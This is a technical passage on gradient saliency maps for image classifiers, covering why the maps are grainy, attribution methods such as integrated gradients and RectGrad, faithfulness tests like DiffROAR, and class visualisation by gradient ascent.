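The theorems also compare gradients at two inputs, whereas a grainy map has unrelated values at neighbouring pixels of one input. In an idealised network whose scores don't change when the photograph shifts by a pixel, the derivative at one pixel equals the derivative at its neighbour after the shift. If the shift changes the gradient completely, neighbouring entries are therefore unrelated. However, a photograph and its shifted copy are much more alike than two random photographs. If they share 90% of their active units in each layer,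 instead of half, the same calculation gives a correlation of $0.9^L$, which is 0.35 after 10 layers and 0.005 after 50. Shattering is therefore a plausible source of grain in very deep networks, but this is an inference from the theorems.

### Irrelevant features that pass the ReLUs

Maps can also be bright on an empty background, which neither kinks nor shattering explains. Kim and colleagues argued that ReLUs let through many features that have little to do with the classification. If a unit that responds to the background is active, the gradient can pass through it to the background pixels.

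They first tested whether the specks mark pixels that the network uses, a possibility that Smilkov and colleagues had left open. They replaced the top left 10-by-10-pixel corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a network on the result. The corner was useless for telling the classes apart, and the network's accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps for test images were still clearly nonzero there. A bright pixel therefore needn't carry any evidence for the class. The derivative is still correct, because training had not taught the network to ignore the corner completely, and changing a pixel there would change the score slightly.

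In another experiment, they separated object from background in 100 correctly classified photographs, then blanked out the network's internal responses at one layer, in random order, over either the object or the background. They measured how far the correct class's score was above the highest of the other nine, and this lead shrank more when they blanked the object's responses. Yet in the feature maps, the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. They judged this by eye and left the measurement to others, so the evidence that networks fail to filter out the background is weaker than the evidence that the background matters less than the object.

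The background's share of the gradient can also grow on the way back. Kim and colleagues displayed the backward signal at successive layers of Inception v4 and saw that background noise was faint near the class scores but strong near the pixels. They attributed this to repeated multiplication, which makes small values grow exponentially. That explanation is incomplete, because the background's share rises only if the background grows faster than the object. If every part of the signal grows by the same factor, the picture stays the same, which is also why a vanishing gradient doesn't explain noise. Suppose the background starts with a tenth of the signal, and each layer doubles the object's part but triples the background's. After five layers, the background has 46% of the total. The pictures show that something like this happens in some photographs, but they don't explain why the two parts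 grow at different rates.

RectGrad thresholds the product of signal and activation at every layer, which removes weak signals before they can accumulate. The product estimates how much a unit contributes to the score. Kim and colleagues illustrated this with the score $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ and the activations (3, 2, 1, 0). The first unit has the largest activation, and the fourth has the largest gradient but is off. The contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so a threshold that keeps only the largest one selects the second unit.

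They set the threshold separately in each layer, as a percentile of that layer's contributions. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles the maps hardly changed, probably because most activations are zero and the threshold stays near zero. In that range the maps resembled guided backpropagation multiplied by the image. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles, the map of a butterfly also highlighted nearby flowers and grass, while above the 95th it highlighted mainly the spots on the wings.

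On CIFAR-10, RectGrad's maps had a smaller share of their total saliency on the background than the other methods' maps, and varied less between neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues also used each method to choose between 10 and 90% of the pixels in every image, blanked them out, and trained new networks on what was left. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy across those percentages.

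| Pixels chosen by | Most important removed (lower is better) | Least important removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.573 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.662 |

The plain gradient did no better than chance, and SmoothGrad did barely better than chance despite its cleaner pictures. RectGrad was clearly good at finding pixels that one can discard. However, this tests whether the pixels contain useful information for a new network, not whether the map explains the old one. Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad maps don't depend on a network's later layers, so a map with little background noise can still contain little information about the class.

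### Pooling and strides

Some of the noise comes from how convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. In the five-pixel strip, the pooling switches turned the gradient (−1, 2) into (−1, 0, 0, 2), with zeros between the positions of the two maxima. Average pooling, which outputs the mean of each window, would have given each position half of its window's gradient, producing (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 1).

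A convolution can also shrink a feature map by moving more than one position at a time. The size of this step is the stride. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give an example with a stride of 2 and the filter

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Because the filter is two pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, it covers each pixel exactly once. A pixel in the top left of its 2×2 block is always multiplied by the top left weight, and so on. If one adds up all the outputs, the gradient of this sum repeats the filter across the whole image:

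$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This pattern would appear whatever the image contained. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the edges would be multiplied by all four weights, and its derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. Taking absolute values would hide the pattern here only because all four weights have the same magnitude. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces similar patterns in computer-generated pictures to the transposed convolution, which image generators use to enlarge their feature maps. The backward pass through a convolutional layer is also a transposed convolution.

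In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much grain each layer adds by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient at each layer. They plotted the average strength of the frequency components against spatial frequency and fitted a straight line. The line falls steeply when the map is smooth and gets flatter as the map gets grainier.

In ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, the line became flatter wherever the backward pass went through max pooling, and checkerboard patterns appeared in the gradient. The other layers made little difference. An untrained ResNet50 behaved much the same, so training wasn't the cause. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, the gradient at the corresponding layers was considerably smoother. This comparison is stronger evidence than the changes in slope, because the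 gradient's resolution also changes at each pooling step, and slopes measured at different resolutions aren't strictly comparable.

In VGG-16, the convolutional layers between the pooling layers smoothed the gradient slightly, so the noise did not increase with every layer. Pooling with a stride of one added less noise than a stride of two, but a stride of four added no more than a stride of two. Some high frequencies remained even with average pooling.

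Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient, a method they called FORGrad. They measured faithfulness with two tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those ranked highest in the map. If the map is good, the class probability falls quickly. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. Their faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. For each method and network, they chose the cut-off frequency with the best score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, then tested it on 1,280 others. The table gives the results for ResNet50.

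| Method | Faithfulness before filtering | After filtering | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | 626 |

Instead of using the gradient, RISE covers random parts of the photograph and records how the output changes, which takes far longer. The filtered gradient came closer to RISE, and filtered SmoothGrad came closer still. Filtering did not improve VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies instead of their mean. It scored 0.36 before filtering and 0.35 after. The filter also helped less on vision transformers, which have no max pooling.

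A higher score could just mean that the tests favour smooth maps. Muzellec and colleagues checked this with random maps, and smooth random blobs scored no better than scattered random pixels (−0.02 against 0.04). They also used the filtered gradient to predict how the network's output would change when the image changed slightly. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as the full gradient's and more accurate than those from a shuffled or all-zero gradient, so the high frequencies contributed little. On a third test, μFidelity, filtering made almost no difference, but this test scored scattered random pixels much higher than random blobs.

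Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the checkerboards at their source. Their simplest method shifts the gradient at each strided convolution by zero or one pixel horizontally and vertically, then averages the four versions. In the example above, every entry becomes (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. They also tried the same shifts in the forward pass, which changes the network's output. In a third method, they replaced each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth reduction in size between them, and trained the replacement to reproduce the original layer's output.

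They measured noise by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, on maps computed at hidden layers of four networks. On average, total variation fell by 12.6% with the replacement layers, 19.5% with shifts applied to the gradient, and 21.8% with shifts applied in the forward pass. The replacement layers lowered ResNet34's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but the forward shifts lowered it from 73.3% to 53.3%.

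Smoother maps did not do better on every test. With DeepLIFT maps on ImageNet, the replacement layers raised the insertion score by 2% but made the deletion score about 12% worse. Shifting the gradient made the deletion score 16% worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that some pixels matter more in the original network because of where they fall on the grid of strides. If so, the checkerboard pattern partly reflects a real quirk of the network.

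### Sharp transitions and the price of smoothing

Abrupt changes have a much larger effect on the gradient than on the score itself. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain this by writing the score as a sum of waves over a pixel's brightness, not over positions in the picture. A slow wave is a part of the score that changes gradually as the pixel gets brighter, and a fast wave is a part that rises and falls many times. The derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so taking the gradient multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency $\omega$.

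Consider a score that depends on two pixels:

$$S = \sin x_1 + 0.02\,\sin 100x_2$$

Changing the second pixel can never move the score by more than 0.04. Yet at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ the gradient is (1, 2), so a saliency map would show the second pixel as brighter. SmoothGrad reverses this order. It averages the gradient over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, which multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the slow wave keeps more than 99% of its amplitude and the fast one almost disappears, so the averaged gradient is about (1, 0).

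The choice of noise level can therefore reverse the order of two pixels. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour proved that this can also happen in a common variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. They warn against adjusting the noise until the map looks right. They suggest either setting the level by a fixed rule, based on the frequencies in the network's score, or averaging the maps over many noise levels, which takes many more backward passes.

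*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) explains how sharp changes in the network's score as a pixel's brightness varies can produce grain across the gradient map. The explanation applies to images in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they do in most photographs. Brightness changes gradually across such images, so a sharp transition in the score can appear as a sharp difference between neighbouring entries of the gradient. They prove that the more high frequencies the network's score contains, the more the gradient map contains.

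They tested this prediction by replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve,

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{kz}\right)$$

which approaches the ReLU as $k$ grows. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping at zero. In the four-pixel network with $k = 0.9$, the gradient for class $a$ is (1.22, 1.22, 0.41, −0.41). Raising $x_3$ from 0.2 to 0.7 changes it only to (1.22, 1.22, 0.52, −0.52).

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with different values of $k$ on pictures of clothing, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training all the networks on a given dataset at the same accuracy. On every dataset, the average spatial frequency of the gradient rose as the curve came closer to a ReLU. The table gives this average for Imagenette, in their units.

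| Method | ReLU network | Smoothed network, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.202 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.177 |

The plain gradient of the smoothed network was less grainy than any map from the ReLU network, including the SmoothGrad map. Kim and colleagues mention that adversarially trained networks, which are trained partly on images altered to mislead them, also have much cleaner saliency maps than ordinary networks.

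The same experiments give little support to the idea that deeper networks have grainier maps. Changing the number of layers had almost no effect on the gradient's spatial frequencies. Batch normalisation raised the high frequencies considerably, and skip connections had only a slight effect. The depth result need not contradict the theory of shattering, because the networks compared had no batch normalisation, and without it the coin-toss assumption behind the $1/2^L$ result fails. They were also trained and fairly shallow, whereas the theorem is about random weights. There is stronger evidence that noise increases as the gradient passes back through a single network, especially at pooling layers, than that it increases from shallow networks to deep ones.

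When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks until they stopped improving, those with smoother curves were less accurate on new images. Smoothing only the map doesn't change the network's accuracy, but the map then describes a smoothed substitute for the network. The researchers estimate how much the substitute differs from the original by the difference in average frequency between its map and the plain gradient. This "explanation gap" is 0.104 for SmoothGrad on the ReLU network and about 0.005 for the smoothed network. The measure is crude, because two maps can have the same average frequency and mark entirely different pixels.

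By this measure the plain gradient is perfectly faithful by definition, so filtering can only make it less faithful. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering made it more faithful on the insertion and deletion tests. The two results are compatible because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes to pixels, whereas those tests replace pixels outright. In the two-pixel example, the plain gradient correctly shows that the score is more sensitive to a tiny change in the second pixel, and SmoothGrad correctly shows that a large change in the first pixel matters more.

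## Whether a large gradient marks a pixel the network relies on

The input gradient measures sensitivity, the effect of a very small change to a pixel. People who look at a saliency map often want the pixel's contribution instead, which is how much of the score is due to the pixel's value. If the score is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the pixels are (1, 5), the sensitivities are 3 and 1, but the contributions are 3 and 5. The two measures can therefore rank pixels differently even in a linear model. In a network with ReLUs, a pixel can account for the entire score and have a gradient of zero.

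### Saturation

Take a network with one pixel and the score

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The score rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the ReLU receives −1 and blocks the gradient, so the derivative is 0 and the saliency map is black. Yet the pixel produced the whole score, because a black pixel would have given a score of 0. This is called saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value doesn't help, since 2 × 0 is still 0. Baehrens and colleagues had found a similar problem where the class probability was flat.

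Removing pixels one at a time can also miss a contribution. Suppose the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and both pixels are 1. The gradient is (0, 0), and setting either pixel to zero leaves the score at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017, partly to deal with saturation. The method uses the gradients at all the images on a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the photograph $x$. The contribution of pixel $i$ is

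$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is how far the pixel moves. For the one-pixel network with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the contribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the entire score. In practice a program averages the gradient at several points along the line. Here, four points (0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75) are enough to give the right answer. In the two-pixel network, each pixel contributes 1/2.

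The contributions always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property known as completeness, so they explain the difference in score between two images and depend on the baseline. For the one-pixel network, a baseline of 0.5 gives a contribution of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0 because the score is already 1 there. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any black pixel, so a black dog's fur gets a contribution of zero even if the network recognises the dog by its colour.

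Higgs and colleagues describe a climate study in which the choice of baseline changed which regions integrated gradients highlighted. Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict a year's average global temperature from a map of that year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributed a prediction of 15.4 °C to the tropics and subtropics. When the baseline was the average map for 1850–1880, the method highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans, because it was now comparing the year with the pre-industrial climate.

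The straight line is also a choice, and a different path can give different attributions. Suppose the score is $x_1x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the photograph is (1, 1). The straight line gives each pixel 1/2, while a path that raises the first pixel and then the second gives them 0 and 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every method of this kind depends on such choices, and that this explains much of the disagreement between methods. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

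When the correct answers are known, one can check whether a method that measures contributions badly still measures sensitivities correctly. Higgs and colleagues did this with their network for the Lorenz system. They used the system's equations to calculate the true sensitivities and two kinds of reference contribution. One multiplied each sensitivity by the input's value, and the other averaged the sensitivities along a path from the system's mean state, as integrated gradients does. Each method agreed best with the reference constructed in the same way. With signs included, the plain gradient's correlations with the methods that weight the gradient by the input were close to zero (−0.08 to 0.02).

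### Pixels that cancel a disturbance

A pixel can have a large gradient and a large contribution without carrying any information about the class. Haufe and colleagues explained this in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, and Kindermans and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017. Suppose that a signal $s$ distinguishes the classes and that a disturbance $d$, such as the strength of the lighting, has nothing to do with them. One pixel records both and the other only the disturbance:

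$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A linear model can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second pixel from the first, so the correct weights are (1, −1). The saliency map is (1, 1), so the second pixel, a "distractor", is as bright as the first, although it can't reveal the class on its own.

Integrated gradients doesn't solve this problem. If the signal is 2 and the disturbance is 3, the pixels are (5, 3) and the score is 2. With a black baseline, the pixels' contributions are 5 and −3.

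Haufe and colleagues recommended looking at how each pixel varies with the model's output over many examples:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

Here the score $S$ equals the signal, which is unrelated to the disturbance, so the result is (1, 0) and only the first pixel stands out. Kindermans and colleagues used this idea to build two methods for deep networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Sixt and colleagues later tested PatternAttribution.

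The result (1, 0) shows where the signal is but describes the model poorly. If the second pixel went from 3 to 0, the score would rise from 2 to 5. The model relies on the distractor because it uses the second pixel to subtract the lighting from the first.

### Is the noise a fault of the map?

Researchers disagree about what the scattered bright pixels in a gradient map mean. Some consider them a fault of the method, because the derivative at a single image reflects tiny fluctuations in the score and misses pixels whose effect on the score has saturated. Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from a map improves its insertion and deletion scores, which supports this view.

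On the other view, the map is accurate, and the network does respond to many pixels people would ignore, as Kim and colleagues' network responded to the corner of random values.

The effect of one such pixel is tiny, but the pixels can act together. Suppose someone changes every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. To first order, the score falls by

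$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

AlexNet has 150,528 input values. If its derivatives had an average size of 0.01 and each value changed by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, it would fall by about 15, which could easily change the label. Such changes, known as adversarial attacks, do mislead ordinary networks, so a grainy gradient describes a real weakness. But this only shows that the network is sensitive to those pixels, which may not help it classify real photographs.

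### The DiffROAR test

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones. They adapted remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a method Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. ROAR trains new networks on partly blanked images, as Kim and colleagues did when they tested RectGrad. A network trained on whole photographs may fail on blanked ones simply because they look unfamiliar, so retraining is necessary.

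Shah and colleagues first trained a network and computed the gradient of its predicted class for every image. They then made two copies of the dataset. One kept only the $k$% of pixel values with the largest gradients, the other only the $k$% with the smallest, and all other values became zero. They trained a new network of the same design on each copy and subtracted the accuracies:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{largest } k\%) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{smallest } k\%)$$

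A random ordering of the pixels gives zero on average. A negative value means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful.

The test covered both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
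|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, SVHN | Positive | Positive, and much higher |
| Two hidden layers, Fashion MNIST | No better than random for most $k$ | Positive |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-10 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

The score rises with the strength of the attacks used during training. Kim and colleagues had found the plain gradient no better than chance, but Shah and colleagues found it worse than chance in ordinary residual networks for small selections of pixels.

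They concluded that the gradients of such networks "grossly violate" the assumption that larger entries are more relevant to the prediction. The test doesn't quite establish this, because it measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, not how much the original relies on them. If the second pixel in the distractor example records the disturbance at half strength, so that $x_2 = d/2$, the correct weights become (1, −2) and the distractor has the larger gradient. A new network trained on the distractor alone could only guess, while one trained on the first pixel would do better. DiffROAR would therefore be negative, even though the gradient describes the original model perfectly.

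A second difficulty is that the pattern of blanked pixels depends on the first network's prediction, so the pattern itself could help the new network guess the class.

### Evidence from other images

To avoid the first problem, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, for which they knew what the network used. Each image consists of two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a patch of straight lines that appears in both classes. Which square is on top is random.

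Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both labelled 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the square with the patch almost never changed the label. Yet the ordinary networks' gradient maps were bright on both the patch and the digit, while the adversarially trained networks' maps showed only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suggested that the ordinary networks' maps were marking places where a digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The ordinary networks' maps now marked the digit and left the patch dark, as the explanation predicts.

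They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input has $d$ blocks. One of the first $d/2$, chosen at random, holds the signal, and the other blocks contain only slight noise. For a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, they showed that some classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has a gradient of equal size on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the rest. The map separates blocks that can hold the signal from blocks that never do, but it doesn't show which block holds it in a particular input.

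A ten-pixel example shows this. In each image, one of the first five pixels is 1 for the first class or −1 for the second, and the other nine are 0. The score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ has the right sign for every image, and its gradient is 1 at each of the first five pixels. When Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on these data, its gradient also had equal weight on all five.

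The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because brightening any of the five pixels would raise the score, but only one of them contributed to it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives that pixel the entire score and the other nine nothing. The method may not do the same in BlockMNIST, where the patch contains bright lines and so differs from a black baseline.

### Why adversarial training cleans up the gradient

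In the ten-pixel case, Shah and colleagues also trained the network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 at every pixel. Its gradient then marked only the pixel with the signal. They left the question of how adversarial training reduces leakage to future work, but simple arithmetic gives one reason. If the signal is 1 and an attacker lowers all the pixels by 0.35, the sum of the first five falls from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, and the label is wrong. A network can withstand the attack by ignoring small values:

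$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.5)\Big]$$

The attack reduces the signal to 0.65, which still adds 0.15 to the score. The four blank pixels add nothing because −0.35 is too low to activate a ReLU. The label therefore stays correct. The gradient of this score is 1 at the pixel with the signal and 0 everywhere else, so a network that resists the attack in this way also has a clean saliency map.

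Adversarial training generally searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. A large derivative at any pixel means that a small change there can raise the loss considerably. Training therefore tends to keep large derivatives only where they help classification enough to outweigh this vulnerability. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that an ordinary network gains accuracy by combining many features that are each weakly related to the class. A small attack can reverse such features, so adversarial training discards them, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

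Etmann and colleagues (2019) connected robustness to the resemblance between the gradient and the image. For a linear score $w^{\top}x$, the smallest change that brings the score to zero has the length

$$\frac{|w^{\top}x|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The alignment between an image and its gradient $w$ is the size of their dot product divided by the length of $w$. For the image (3, 4), it is 3 if $w$ is (1, 0) and 5 if $w$ is (3, 4). It is largest when the gradient is proportional to the image. The relation between alignment and robustness to adversarial changes is exact for linear models and weaker for deep networks. A gradient can resemble the photograph without marking the evidence for a class, so maps should not be judged by their looks. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces such pictures by copying the input image.

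Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argued that a network's gradients look meaningful if the network is much less sensitive to changes that lead away from realistic images, such as added grain, than to changes that turn one realistic image into another. They call this off-manifold robustness.

Suppose two pixels are equal in every real image. Linear models with weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (10, −8) then give identical scores on these images, because each pair of weights adds up to 2. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1, which never happens in real images, changes the scores by 0, 0.2 and 1.8. The three models therefore can't be distinguished using ordinary training data, but training on altered images favours (1, 1), which also gives the smoothest map.

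This example helps clarify the dispute about noise. The grain in the gradient (10, −8) is a true property of the model, and an attacker could use it. But it has no effect on the score of any real image, so it doesn't help explain how the model classifies those images.

Zhang and Zhu (2019) showed in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* that adversarial training changes more than the fine grain of saliency maps. They made SmoothGrad maps for ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. The maps from the adversarially trained networks were much sparser and followed the outlines of objects. To check whether the networks really used different features, Zhang and Zhu used a program to replace the textures in the test photographs while keeping the shapes. The table gives each network's accuracy on the original photographs and on the altered versions of those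 it had classified correctly. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and Caltech-256 has 257 classes of larger ones.

| Training | Tiny ImageNet, original | Altered | Caltech-256, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 7.3% | 83.3% | 16.8% |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 60.4% | 7.2% | 69.0% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial | 61.9% | 20.5% | 72.2% | 21.1% |

The underfitted network, a control, was about as inaccurate on the original photographs as the adversarially trained one, but it did no better than the ordinary network on the altered ones. Adversarial training therefore made the network depend less on texture, and its advantage didn't simply come from lower accuracy on the originals.

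Since the same method gives a clean map for one network and a noisy map for another, much of the noise must come from the network. This favours the view that the map accurately reflects the network, but it doesn't make the ordinary network's map a good explanation. In BlockMNIST, that map was bright on a patch that could be removed without changing the label. The clean map of an adversarially trained network can't explain an ordinary network either, because the two use different features.

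### Scores in current tests

The plain gradient does poorly on the insertion and deletion tests by the standards of 2026. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divided photographs into 64 regions and compared ways of ranking the regions. The table gives results for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly.

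| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 |

Greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that raises the network's response the most. It needs about 4,000 runs of the network per photograph, whereas the gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. Its insertion score is high partly because the search optimises almost exactly what the test measures. The gradient's low score still means that it is a poor guide to which regions would restore the prediction if everything else were blank, which is a test of large changes. Integrated gradients should do better in theory, but the one comparison here, on a different network, was mixed. On the ResNet-101 version of the image classifier CLIP, a version of integrated gradients scored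 0.343 on insertion against 0.339 for the plain gradient, and was slightly worse on deletion.

Other tests compare a map with an outline that people drew around the object. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used such outlines to test whether larger networks have better maps. The study covered 11 networks, with 7 million to 303 million weights, and used photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. Doctors had marked infected areas in one set of X-rays and pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in the other.

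Their first measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the map's $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the outline, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the outlined area. A random map would score the fraction of the image that the outline covers, so the average of that fraction is the chance level. The table shows the range over the 11 networks.

| Images | Chance | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
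|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.320–0.367 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.313–0.458 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.247–0.296 | 0.201–0.235 | 0.195–0.349 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

On the pet photographs, the plain gradient scored only slightly better than chance, although nearly all the networks classified them almost perfectly. Its scores on the pneumothorax X-rays were very low, but the outlines there cover just 1.4% of the image, so chance is low too, and some networks' maps scored more than twice that level.

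Network size made little difference to the scores. On the pets, the plain gradient scored 0.337 for ResNet-18 and 0.345 for ResNet-101. Cedro and Chlebus made 90 comparisons between networks of the same family, using five explanation methods and two measures. They found no significant difference in 48. The largest network was best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small. Pretraining on a large dataset didn't consistently help either. Of 60 comparisons, it improved the scores in 15 and failed to improve them in 15 others that showed a significant difference.

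The second measure, dual-polarity precision, makes some of these comparisons less informative than they seem. It averages the share of the positive values that fall inside the outline and the share of the negative values that fall outside. In a gradient map, positive and negative values usually lie side by side. If a share $q$ of each falls inside the outline, the measure is

$$\frac{q + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

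no matter how large $q$ is. A gradient map that lay entirely on the animal would get the same 0.5 as one that missed it. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and a related method all scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for every network, and they account for 27 of the 90 comparisons. The measure treats a negative value as evidence against the class, but in a plain gradient it only means that the score would rise if the pixel got darker.

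Even a perfect measure of overlap would not show why a map scores low. The network may be using something outside the object's outline, as Cedro and Chlebus suggest may be true of their pneumothorax networks, and a correct map should then score badly. Or the network may be using the outlined area and the map may fail to show it. To distinguish these cases, one would have to blank out the outlined area and see whether the prediction changes, as Shah and colleagues did with the patch in BlockMNIST.

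## How gradient ascent produces a picture of a class

Class visualisation follows the input gradient over many steps, whereas a saliency map uses it once. The visualisation method comes from research on networks that had no classes.

### Maximising the response of one unit

The weights of each unit in a network's first layer form a small picture. Units in higher layers take their input from other units, so their weights don't form a picture. One way to study a higher unit is to collect the training images to which it responds most strongly. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out that it is unclear how many of these images to keep or how to find what they have in common, and that the unit may respond to only part of each image. They proposed searching all possible images, not just the training images, for those that produce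 the strongest response.

If $h(x)$ is the unit's activation for the image $x$, they looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert = \rho} h(x)$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert$ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and $\rho$ is a fixed number. Without this limit, increasing the contrast alone could often raise the activation.

Erhan and colleagues began with an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient of the activation, moved the image a step in that direction, and rescaled it so that its norm matched the average norm of the training images. They repeated this until the activation almost stopped rising. Pixel values could go outside the range from 0 to 1, and restricting them to that range made the pictures worse.

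They tried the method on two kinds of network, both trained without labels. One was a deep belief network, which learns what its training images have in common well enough to generate new ones. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, in which each layer learns to restore an input that noise has corrupted. The datasets were 2.5 million distorted versions of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural photographs, at 12 by 12 pixels. For the digits, some pictures for third-layer units looked like rough digits. For the photographs, some higher units responded to corners.

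Erhan and colleagues ran the ascent from nine random images for each unit. Most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks. They also fed each picture to the other units in the layer, and it mostly activated the unit they had made it for.

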